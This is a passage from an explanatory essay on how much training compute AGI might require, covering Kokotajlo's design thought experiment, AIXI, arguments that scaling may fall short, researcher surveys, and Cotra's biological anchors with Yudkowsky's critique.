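That works only if the new evidence affects all the smaller guesses equally, and it might not. Suppose two coin tosses decide how much compute AGI needs. If the first coin lands heads, AGI needs little compute. If the first lands tails and the second heads, it needs a lot, and if both land tails, AGI is impossible. The chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. You now learn that the second coin landed heads, so AGI is possible. Dividing the lost 25% in proportion would raise the chance that AGI needs little compute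 to 67%. But the tosses are independent, so that chance should stay at 50%, and the chance that AGI needs a lot should rise to 50%.

AGI at 10²⁷ FLOP might similarly depend on a lucky discovery, and the five designs aren't evidence of whether anyone will make that discovery. Kokotajlo's point about precision still has some merit, because the case for 10³⁵ FLOP would be nearly as good at 10³⁴ or 10³³. That case gets weaker with each tenfold reduction in compute, but how quickly is a matter of judgement.

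By late 2026, developers were much of the way to six orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3. If the largest training run used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, as the earlier trend suggests, physical compute had grown by four orders of magnitude since GPT-3. If algorithms also became 1.3, 3 or 6 times as efficient each year for those six years, effective compute had grown by about five, seven or nine orders. At the middle rate, developers have already passed six orders, but AI has not yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

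Carlsmith put 25% on the first six orders and 65% on all twelve. If the first six were not enough, his chance of success in the next six would be

(65 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25) ≈ 53%.

It is too early to rule out the first six orders completely, though, because economies take years to absorb a new technology.

### Do the designs show anything?

Carlsmith objected that the thought experiment persuades mainly because a trillion sounds like a lot. Kokotajlo said that a trillion didn't feel like anything to him, which was why he had described particular projects. He said his real argument was that performance had improved predictably with scale and that new abilities, such as learning from a few examples, had appeared along the way. But he admitted that he had never set it out properly.

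Another reviewer liked the question but thought the designs described only the inputs and not the results. For GPT-3's training budget, somebody could have evolved bureaucracies built on GPT-3, with 1,600 generations and 100,000 calls per run. No one did, and no one knows what it would have achieved. Without knowing how results depend on these numbers, it is hard to know what 50,000 generations and 100 million calls would add. Kokotajlo agreed that he could have argued for what the designs would achieve, and said he hadn't partly for lack of space and partly because he was wary of publishing a convincing recipe for AGI.

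In 2021 Kokotajlo himself gave a 20% chance that the scaling laws would level off within about six orders of magnitude. If they did, Amp(GPT-7) and OmegaStar would probably fail, though the other three designs don't rely on those laws. Carlsmith pointed to early signs of trouble in DeepMind's results for Gopher, where larger models did little better at mathematics and logical reasoning, and sometimes did worse. GPT-5 later got full marks for mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. But by then developers were also using reinforcement learning to train models to reason, so its score doesn't show that scale alone would have been enough.

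Kokotajlo put another 10% probability on slow feedback being the obstacle. A model that predicts words learns from every word, but a model learning to run a company might not get feedback on a decision for months, and would need far more compute to get the same number of lessons. In that case, twelve orders of magnitude more compute might produce excellent chatbots but nothing transformative.

### The worm

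Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought designs like these leave out too many details. For Neuromorph, somebody has to decide how the neurons connect and how sensory signals enter. A wrong choice might produce gibberish forever, and trying every choice would soon use up the budget. Shah expected the worst of these problems to become apparent only when someone attempted the project. Kokotajlo had heard that neural networks "want to work", and expected the search to find something at least as good as an ordinary network of the same size.

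Shah proposed a test on *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny worm with 302 neurons. If Neuromorph could produce a human-like mind, a small version of it should produce a worm. Simulating 100 worms for a day each, over 100 generations, would take

302 neurons × (1.2 × 10⁶ FLOP per second) × 86,400 seconds × 100 × 100 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

By Shah's estimate that cost about $3 in 2021, yet neither of them knew of a convincing simulated worm.

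Kokotajlo replied that worms may be unusually hard to simulate for their size. Every worm has the same 302 neurons in the same places, so its genes might specify each neuron individually. Human genes can't do that for tens of billions of neurons and must rely on more general rules. Shah answered that even if worms were a hundred times harder, the experiment would cost only $300. Kokotajlo also doubted that researchers had seriously tried this kind of search, since they want to learn how worms work and wouldn't learn that from a random design that wriggles. Shah mentioned a 2005 project that had used a genetic algorithm and got some wormlike behaviour, but neither of them had studied the literature.

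The $3 figure also makes the test look fairer than it is. Neuromorph tries 10 billion brains, while Shah's version tries only 10,000 worms. Trying 10 billion worms would take about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, as much as training GPT-3, so it is unsurprising that nobody had used that much compute on a worm.

Simulated worms have improved since. In 2024 researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published BAAIWorm, in which 136 simulated neurons control a simulated body. The simulated worm reproduced the zigzag path that real worms take towards something that attracts them. But the researchers built it from measurements of real worms, so its success is weak evidence about whether Neuromorph would work, because Neuromorph fills in the missing details by trial and error.

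### Unlimited compute

Kokotajlo concedes that enough compute would "obviously" produce transformative AI. One reason he gives is that neural networks are universal function approximators, so a large enough network can approximate almost any mapping from inputs to outputs as closely as you like. This guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. His other reason is that developers could search through possible architectures until they found the right one. He therefore thinks people should argue about whether a large but limited amount of compute is enough, and he proposes 10³⁵ FLOP as the limit.

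AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, shows what unlimited compute could do without any training. Its hypotheses are all possible computer programs that take the agent's actions as input and predict what it will see and how much reward it will get. AIXI discards the programs that mispredicted the past and gives each remaining one a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so simpler explanations count for more. It then picks the action with the highest weighted sum of present and future rewards.

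For example, suppose two programs are left, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, eight times the other's 2⁻¹³. It predicts a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. The longer one predicts 0 for left and 10 for right. Counting the smaller weight as 1, the totals are

left: 8 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 8
right: 8 × 0 + 1 × 10 = 10

AIXI goes right, because the less likely program promises a much larger reward.

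No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which ones will ever finish. Hutter's bounded version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to *l* bits long and gives each at most *t* steps per decision. Here each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will earn, and AIXItl follows the one with the highest estimate. To keep out boastful programs, it accepts only those with a proof that they never overestimate. Leaving aside the search for proofs, each decision costs about

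*t* × 2ˡ steps.

If each program gets a million steps and each step takes one FLOP, 10²³ FLOP is enough to run 10¹⁷ programs, or every program up to 56 bits long (seven characters of text). A trillion times more compute would extend this to 96 bits, or 12 characters, and a single decision would use all of it. Running every program up to 1,000 bits long, or 125 characters, would take about 10³⁰⁷ FLOP per decision, far more than any physical computer could do.

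Training a network takes far less compute than trying every possible setting of its parameters. GPT-3's parameters take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each, so trying every setting would mean testing 2 to the power of 2.8 trillion networks. Training found a good setting with 3 × 10²³ FLOP because each step calculates which way to adjust every parameter.

If some program could do what a human brain does, exhaustive search with enough compute would therefore almost certainly find AGI. Whether a trained network would ever reach AGI is a separate question.

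The five designs fall between these extremes. OmegaStar and GPT-7 are networks that developers would train in familiar ways. Crystal Nights and Neuromorph use compute to search for a method nobody has yet, though with far more guidance than AIXItl. Someone who holds the algorithm-limited view could therefore expect Crystal Nights to succeed at 10³⁵ FLOP and still deny that GPT-7 would be AGI at any size.

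## Reasons to think no size would be enough

Someone who thinks GPT-7 would not be AGI at any size needs a reason to expect scaling to stop short of AGI. Diminishing returns alone are not enough, because they only mean that AGI would take more compute, unless performance levels off below the level of AGI. *Position* (2026), which argues for building AGI out of systems of agents, nonetheless treats the shrinking gains from bigger models as an inevitable bottleneck.

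In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Gary Marcus says scaling laws are observations, like the old trend of ever denser computer chips, and not properties of the universe. Such trends can end without any sign in the earlier data. Processor clock speeds, for example, rose for decades and then stalled in the 2000s. But this doesn't tell us which abilities would stall, or why. Four other arguments address those questions.

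### The imitation ceiling

Training on text rewards a model for predicting what the writer put next. If a page begins "Here is my proof of the Riemann hypothesis", an unsolved problem in mathematics, the most likely continuation is a wrong proof, because every such page so far has contained one. A better predictor would write a more convincing wrong proof. Marcus calls language models "deeply flawed imitators", and Emily Bender and colleagues called them "stochastic parrots", meaning that they produce fluent language without understanding it.

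This argument doesn't rule out AGI, because AGI only has to match people. A model that could predict what any competent lawyer or engineer would write next could do a lot of their work.

*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents a debate between an imaginary believer and an imaginary sceptic. The believer argues, much as Branwen did, that predicting text well takes understanding. The sceptic answers that Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and that knowing it afterwards didn't make him more intelligent. Training compresses the world's text into a model, so the model might contain the results of a great deal of thinking and still be unable to think of anything new. LeCun makes the same distinction in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, where he paraphrases the psychologist Jean Piaget as saying that intelligence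 is what you do when you don't know.

Reinforcement learning changes the argument because it rewards results instead of resemblance to human text. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became better than any human player. Patel's believer expects the same process to work for language models. If a model completes a 500-line programming task once in 100 tries, training strengthens whatever it did that time, so it soon succeeds 10 times in 100, then 90, and can move on to 1,000-line tasks.

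This requires a way to check the answers and an occasional success to start from. If an attempt uses 10¹⁶ FLOP and the model succeeds once in a trillion tries, the first success alone would take about 10²⁸ FLOP, slightly more than Colossus 2 could do in nine months.

Patel's sceptic objected in 2023 that nobody had shown reinforcement learning adding abilities rather than bringing out ones the model already had. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved more problems. Researchers at Nvidia then trained a small model with reinforcement learning for much longer, and it solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt. Both results make sense if short training mostly makes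 existing abilities more reliable and longer training can add new ones.

Mathematics is a cleaner test, because a proof of an open problem can't be copied. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website of problems that Paul Erdős posed, many of them still open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom replied that GPT-5 had only found published solutions he hadn't known about, which is what you would expect from an excellent imitator.

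By contrast, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof for Problem 728 in January 2026. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step, so nobody has to take either company's word that it is valid. Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what Erdős meant, or whether the result is new, so people had to judge both. The mathematician Terence Tao concluded that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously and that the result was new as far as anyone knew, though similar results with similar proofs already existed.

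In R&D World, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, tells of a physicist who gave a model a problem he had worked on for some time and got a solution 12 hours later. This is much weaker evidence than the previous example, because Brockman names neither the physicist nor the problem.

One checked proof refutes the claim that models can only reproduce what their training text contains. But models may still go beyond human text only where something can check their work, and no program can check whether a business strategy is wise. Patel's believer replies that a model doesn't need a perfect judge, as long as it judges reasoning better than it produces it. That may be true, but agents' judgment didn't seem to help Mollick's paper, which they criticised until it was 182 pages long.

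### Learning on the job

Most people get much better at a job over their first year, but a standard language model doesn't, because its parameters stay fixed after training. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in The Decoder in 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but he thinks they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. According to The Decoder, a panel of 24 researchers convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) also found in 2025 that AI systems can't learn continuously and lack people's structured memory for events.

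A bigger model could store more before its release, but still nothing afterwards.

Models learn quickly from whatever is in their input. In 2023 a model might correctly name Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but fail to say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. It could easily answer that question if the user put the first fact in the input. But a model loses what it learned from its input when the input ends, and lasting learning requires training on many examples.

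Patel's sceptic gives the example of a child who hears that the sun is at the centre of the solar system and immediately sees the night sky differently. A model trained on no other astronomy couldn't learn this from one copy of Copernicus, because each training example changes its parameters only slightly. The believer hopes that large networks will eventually learn from single insights, and points to "grokking", in which a network memorises its examples and then, after much more training, finds the general rule. The sceptic answers that this is still orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning.

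The measurements so far are mixed. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, which counts against the view that a model buildable today could be AGI. SEAL, built in 2025 by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT, counts in its favor. In SEAL, a language model writes its own study material about a passage and then trains on it. The model later answered 47% of questions correctly without the passage in front of it, compared with 33.5% when it had trained only on the passage itself. But it gradually forgot earlier passages as it studied new ones.

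The ARC-AGI-3 results also suggest that a harness can make up for some of the missing memory, at least in short games.

If notes or extra training turn out to be enough, the argument shows that a bigger model wouldn't help, but not that AGI is far away. How much notes can help depends on how much of a job people can write down. A nurse can write down a ward's routines, but may not be able to say how she knows that a patient is getting worse.

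### How many steps fit before an answer

Transformers also have a mathematical limit. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before it. Making the layers wider lets the model do more computation in parallel, but doesn't increase the number of steps it can do in sequence.

For example, you can build a sequence by starting with 7, squaring it, dividing by 55 and keeping the remainder, then repeating these steps on each result. The sequence begins 7, 49, 36, 31, 26. With a number as small as 55, a model could memorise the answers. But if you replace 55 with a number hundreds of digits long whose factors nobody knows, there is no known way to get the thousandth result without working through all the results before it.

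Suppose, generously, that each layer can do one squaring. A model with 100 layers can then do 100 squarings before it answers, so it can't answer a question about the thousandth. Bigger models have more layers, but the number of layers grows much more slowly than the number of parameters. GPT-3 has 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 but only twice as many layers. At that rate, going from GPT-3's 96 layers to 1,000 would take about ten million times as many parameters, and the resulting model still couldn't answer a question about the two-thousandth squaring.

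William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have proved more generally that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. Computer scientists believe, but haven't proved, that such circuits can't solve many problems an ordinary computer handles easily.

The limit disappears if the model can write down its intermediate results. Once it has written 49, it can read that back and use all its layers again to get 36. A model with *L* layers that writes *T* tokens can therefore do up to about

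*L* × *T* steps in a row,

and it can do a longer calculation just by writing more. Merrill and Sabharwal proved this side as well. With enough intermediate steps, a transformer can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question.

The drawback is the amount of computation needed at run time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and uses two FLOP per active parameter for each token, or about 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If each of the 1,000 results takes 100 tokens, the whole answer takes about 10¹⁶ FLOP, even without any written intermediate steps. A short computer program could do the same calculation with roughly a million multiplications. Mistakes also accumulate. If the model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it has a 37% chance of getting all 1,000 right.

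A model with a harness could write that program and run it. So the limit is real, but it applies to a bare model that has to answer immediately, which isn't how people use the models of 2026 for hard problems. The proofs also cover only what a transformer could compute with the right parameters, not whether training would find those parameters. Van Rooij and colleagues' claimed proof is closer to that second question.

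### Experience that nobody has recorded

A shortage of text limits how large a model anyone can usefully train, but even unlimited text might lack some knowledge. AAAI (2025), the report of the society's panel, argues in its discussion of embodied AI (AI with a body, such as a robot) that writers leave out the everyday knowledge they assume everyone has, and that an agent can get this common sense only by interacting with the world. For example, people learn what "knead the dough until it is elastic" means by handling dough.

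People who think no size would be enough don't think video would solve the problem, because watching doesn't teach a system how to act. Watching alone also makes it hard to find causes. A system that only watches will learn that umbrellas and rain go together, while one that can act could open an umbrella and find that this doesn't make it rain.

LeCun shares part of this view, since he thinks language models lack sensory grounding. According to Sarma and colleagues, his proposed alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, would learn abstract representations of the world by observing it instead of predicting tokens. In 2024, LeCun said human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

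Where recordings don't exist, compute can generate simulated experience instead. This works well where the simulation is accurate, as it is for board games and increasingly for robots, but nobody has an accurate simulation of how customers will react to a new product. The AAAI researchers ask whether simulated agents are "doomed to succeed", meaning that they might do well only in the simulation.

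Experience also takes time. A company could collect 10,000 years of experience in one year by having 10,000 copies of a model each work on a different year-long project, but it would need 10,000 real projects and clients willing to let a beginner run them.

The argument doesn't establish a permanent limit, and the AAAI researchers don't claim one. They say that a body is sufficient but not strictly necessary for learning about causes, and they see no intrinsic obstacle to building embodied agents that perform at human level. Language models can also already learn some things by acting, as when a model runs a program and it crashes. The argument is strongest for definitions of AGI that include physical work, such as a literal reading of OpenAI's charter, and weaker for definitions that cover only work at a computer.

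### What researchers believe

LeCun said in early 2025 that nobody would get to human-level AI just by scaling up language models. Fortune (2025) reported that most academics in the field seemed to agree, citing a survey that accompanied the AAAI report. In that survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

"Current AI approaches" covers more than language models, so the 76% doubted a broad range of methods. But the question was only about scaling them up, so someone who expected AGI by 2030 after one modest new idea should also have answered "unlikely".

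Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies, and about a fifth were students. They could choose which topics to answer questions about, and only 31% answered those on embodied AI, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when models that reason at length were only starting to appear. For many respondents, "current approaches" probably didn't include much of what developers were using by late 2026.

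A newer survey found less agreement. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published on AI. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training.

| Does AGI need a fundamental breakthrough? | Share of the 103 researchers |
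|---|---|
| Yes, it does | 52.4% |
| Current methods might be enough | 26.2% |
| Current methods are enough | 19.4% |

The fall from 76% to 52% doesn't show that people changed their minds, because the two surveys asked different people different questions. The 52% also comes from 103 respondents, so it would have a margin of error of about ten points even if they were a random sample of the field.

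The answers are also not entirely consistent. In the same survey, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, but only 19.4% said that current methods are enough. So at least three people think AGI already exists but aren't sure that current methods are enough to build it.

Researchers' track record is a reason to give these surveys less weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. However, this is evidence about the speed of progress, which Todd attributes to reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and agent software as well as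 bigger training runs. It doesn't show that size alone would have been enough.

According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, a 12-person panel for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence credited scaling in November 2026 with the main advances of the past five years. But the panel thought that new, high-quality data was running short and that scaling had become too expensive. It expected developers to make more progress from then on with better algorithms and with smaller models that think for longer. This is mostly a claim about cost, and developers already give their models more time to reason.

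After arguing both sides, Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, along with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040. He gave the other 30% to the sceptic's view that nothing like a language model will reach AGI.

### Could a model invent what is missing?

Even if one of these ceilings is real and no model built with existing methods would be AGI, a large enough model might still work out what is missing. Developers would then need only enough compute for a model that can do that research. That amount could be finite even if no amount of compute would produce AGI with existing methods. Dario Amodei expects something like this, with AI systems that are good at coding and research helping to produce the next generation.

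Sarma and colleagues describe the opposite view, that present architectures fall short of AGI and can't invent the architectures that would reach it. On this view, a fundamental advance takes a creative leap that these systems can't reliably make, so people would have to make it first.

Which view is right depends on what the models lack. A model might lack physical know-how, such as the feel of dough, and still be very good at designing neural networks. A lack of originality would block both AGI and the research that leads to it. Poor long-term memory falls in between, because written notes can partly make up for it in a research project.

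Some inventions might not need a creative leap, because AI research is partly checkable. You can train a small network with a new design and see whether it reaches a lower loss. A hundred days on Colossus 2 would be enough to test about 300,000 designs at 10²² FLOP each. But if a design helps only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for some of the most important ones, the tests have to be bigger, and the same compute would cover only about 300 of them at 10²⁵ FLOP each. With so few tests, success would depend much more on whether the model has good ideas about what to try.

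The published evidence Sarma and colleagues collect on this is limited and getting old. In a 2024 study, AI agents beat human experts at research engineering tasks when time was short, but people made better use of extra time. Developers' own estimates of how much AI helps them aren't very reliable. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The most useful records, such as the companies' own productivity data, are private.

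Many researchers seem to expect the necessary breakthrough soon. In the Cybernews survey, 66% said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, and 52.4% thought it needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must believe both.

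## Estimates from the brain and from evolution

To estimate how large a finite compute requirement would be, some forecasters start with how much computation the human brain does, or how much evolution did before producing it, because the brain is the one system everybody accepts as generally intelligent. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the best-known attempt while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Like Davidson after her, she assumes researchers have two to five years to adapt the methods of 2020. She estimates the requirement for a transformative model, which she expects to automate either a wide range of jobs or the hardest parts of science and engineering. This comes close to many definitions of AGI.

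Her "anchors" are six quantities from biology that might resemble the requirement. She gives each a probability.

### From a brain to a training run

Three of the anchors start from an ordinary neural network with about as much computing power as a brain. The compute needed to train it is

training compute = F × H × D.

F is the computation the model does per second of experience. A second of experience is the time a model takes to process as much material as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words. H is the horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. D is the number of data points, each one horizon length of experience.

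Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, ten times Byrnes's figure. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and twice a second. Cotra then multiplies her estimate by ten because she expects 2020 designs to be less efficient than the brain, so F is 10¹⁶.

She then estimates the number of parameters. Typical networks do between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. To keep up with a person, a model might have to process inputs at a rate between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. (People speak about 2.5 words a second and react in about a quarter of a second.) Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, and she settles on about 30. This gives the model 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than her estimate of the number of synapses in the brain.

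For the data she uses a scaling law:

D = 1,700 × parameters⁰·⁸.

Doubling the parameters therefore takes only about 1.7 times as many data points. A model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would need about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or roughly two per parameter.

If the horizon is nine hours, or about 32,000 seconds, the total is

10¹⁶ × 32,000 × (6.5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

The model would train on about 660 billion years of experience. Nine hours is the middle of Cotra's medium range. She combined probability distributions instead of single values, and her median for this anchor was lower, at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

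Chinchilla's rule, which appeared two years later, gives a rough check on the shortest horizons. At 20 tokens per parameter, a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, and 6 × parameters × tokens comes to about 10³¹ FLOP, which is also her median for a short horizon. The agreement makes sense because a model that predicts text gets feedback after every token.

### How long is the horizon?

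Cotra calls horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. It could be anything from one second to several years, and the compute requirement grows in proportion to it.

Her argument for a long horizon starts from how slowly networks learn. AlphaStar practised for the equivalent of 400,000 years, while a professional player trains for a few. A transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as quickly as a person does, and she doubts that anyone could design such a learning method by hand. Training would have to discover the method, a process called meta-learning. Evolution seems to have done this for animals, but each of its trials lasted a generation. Similarly, finding out which of two models is better at learning a trade might take months of watching them both.

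She works through a smaller case, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game in an hour. She guesses that it would need a network somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per second:

10¹¹ × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)⁰·⁸ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That much compute would have cost about $200 million in 2020. Training GPT-4 took about the same amount. Astra, which learned ARC-AGI-3's small games, took about 200 times as much if its training run was near the 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP that the earlier trend suggests. This doesn't show that the estimate was too low, because OpenAI also trained Astra to do many other things.

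Several things can also shorten the horizon. People can reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later, as parents praise children for brushing their teeth. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and then chain them together. Skills may carry over from short tasks to long ones. OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match takes around twenty, because its quick reactions made up for mediocre strategy.

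A real training run would probably mix horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. Suppose skills come in timescales of 1 second, 10 seconds, 100 seconds and so on, up to about 32 years. If 80% of the data is for the shortest timescale, 80% of the remainder for the next, and so on, the average horizon is about 15 minutes. If each share is 20% instead, the average is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute.

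### The six anchors and their weights

The three network anchors differ only in horizon. The short one covers 1 second to 17 minutes, the medium one 17 minutes to 12 days, and the long one 12 days to 32 years.

The **lifetime** estimate assumes that training a model takes about as much computation as a brain does while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain would use only 10²⁴ FLOP in a billion seconds, or 32 years. Cotra multiplies this total by 1,000, partly because existing models needed much more experience than people do. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about 3,000 years' worth of text.

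She then gives less weight to amounts of compute that companies could already afford, because somebody would have trained a transformative model if so little were enough. This raises the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. It is the weakest step in the derivation, because nobody in 2020 had trained a model with anything near 10²⁶ FLOP, and Jones found that the people with the money didn't believe in scaling. The absence of a transformative model was therefore poor evidence that those amounts of compute were too small.

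The **genome anchor** is based on the human genome, which holds about 750 megabytes of information yet can specify how a brain grows. This anchor keeps the brain's computing power but gives the model only 750 million parameters and a horizon of about five years. Cotra is sceptical because a mouse's genome is about as large as ours. If genomes were the right guide, a model that learns new video games would have cost only about $2 million to train, but nobody had one by 2020.

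**Evolution.** The last anchor counts the computation in every animal brain since the first neurons, about 600 million years ago. Cotra takes the average ancestor to be like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second, with 10²¹ of them alive at any time:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × (10⁴ FLOP per second) = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods | Weight |
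|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP (10²⁴ before adjustment) | 5% |
| Network, short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Network, long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | not estimated | 10% |

A summary by Epoch AI gives slightly different figures, with a median of 10³² and a weight of 15% for the short horizon, and a median of 10³⁷ and a weight of 20% for the long horizon. With either set of figures, if the weights are added in order of compute, starting with the lowest anchor, they reach 50% around the medium horizon, so the overall median is near 10³⁵.

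The final 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters that trains networks, might get stuck and never find a transformative model. The model might also have to be far larger than a brain or need far more data. Cotra doesn't say how much compute would be enough in these cases, and she assumes in her forecast that transformative AI then won't arrive this century. The 10% therefore includes the view that no size would be enough.

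She could accept 25% here but doesn't see how anyone would defend 50%. By her estimate, evolution did more computation in a single second than AlphaStar did in its whole training run, yet AlphaStar plays StarCraft, while the first animals with neurons resembled tiny jellyfish. Evolution was also wasteful. Populations were as large as the food supply allowed, and a good design could easily be lost to bad luck.

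A commenter on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, a post by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, thought this gave too little weight to a possible shortage of training data and suitable training environments. Another commenter replied that a company spending $10 billion on compute could spend another $1 billion to employ 2,000 professionals for five years to build them. That would help more with tasks people can set and grade than with experience that takes years to unfold.

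### Compared with what anyone can build

Two other estimates can be compared with Cotra's. Davidson's median for AGI was about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Kokotajlo's figure was 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of Davidson's.

The table compares each estimate with 10²⁸ FLOP, slightly more than Colossus 2 could do in nine months. The last two columns adjust for algorithmic progress since each estimate's base year, at two of the rates given earlier. The base year is 2020 for Cotra's anchors, 2022 for Davidson, and assumed to be 2022 for Kokotajlo.

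| Estimate | Multiple of 10²⁸ FLOP | If efficiency grew 3 times a year | If it grew 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1 | within reach | within reach |
| Kokotajlo | 30 | within reach | within reach |
| Network, short horizon | 1,000 | 1.4 | within reach |
| Genome | 300,000 | 400 | 6 |
| Network, medium horizon | 3 million | 4,000 | 60 |
| Davidson | 100 million | 1.2 million | 80,000 |
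| Network, long horizon | 10 billion | 14 million | 210,000 |
| Evolution | 10 trillion | 14 billion | 210 million |

Without algorithmic progress, only the lifetime anchor is below the compute limit. If algorithms improve by a factor of 1.3 a year, which is Byrnes's rate, six years of progress reduce the requirement less than fivefold, and little changes. At a factor of three a year, Kokotajlo's estimate falls below the limit and the short-horizon anchor nearly does. The medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, is still thousands of times too large.

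The last two columns probably make the anchors that require the most compute look easier to reach than they are. Researchers measure algorithmic progress mainly on tasks with quick feedback, such as predicting text. A technique that helps a network learn more from each token doesn't necessarily help it learn from a project that takes a year.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a veteran writer on AI risk, rejects the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He presents his case as imaginary conversations with forecasters, starting in 1988. That year, Moravec published an estimate that the brain does 10¹³ operations a second and that computers would match it by about 2010. Computers did so in 2008, but strong AI didn't follow.

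Yudkowsky's central example is electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once a computer can draw 20 watts, because we know too much about how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we don't know the details.

He argues that a neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything a brain does at the speed of perception has to fit into roughly 100 sequential steps. The brain makes up for this with enormous numbers of neurons working at once. A chip can do a billion steps in a row. Fast sequential steps can imitate slow parallel ones, but the reverse isn't generally true, so a good enough designer could build a mind that uses less computation than a brain.

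He argues that the compute needed for AGI depends on how much people know about building it, and that biology gives only one data point, about a method no engineer would use. Because knowledge rarely gets lost, he expects estimates based on the most compute-intensive known method to be predictably too high. He adds that forecasts of this kind always seem to put AGI thirty years away, as Cotra's did.

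Cotra does allow for better algorithms, by assuming that the compute requirement halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky doubts that this allowance is large enough. At that rate, a network without the transformer or any other technique invented after 2017 should match GPT-2 with only about twice the compute. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of transformers with older networks supports his doubts, since they estimate that transformers reduce the compute needed by far more than a factor of two.

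The electricity example is less convincing than that test. More electricity improves a network only if it powers more computation, whereas more computation has improved networks fairly steadily over many orders of magnitude. This makes computation a more sensible thing to compare than electricity, though it doesn't mean the brain's number is the right one.

### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky makes a similar point in his reply. He would take an estimate based on power consumption seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if it had reached insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power consumption, and if no better measure were available. He believes the first two conditions roughly hold for computation.

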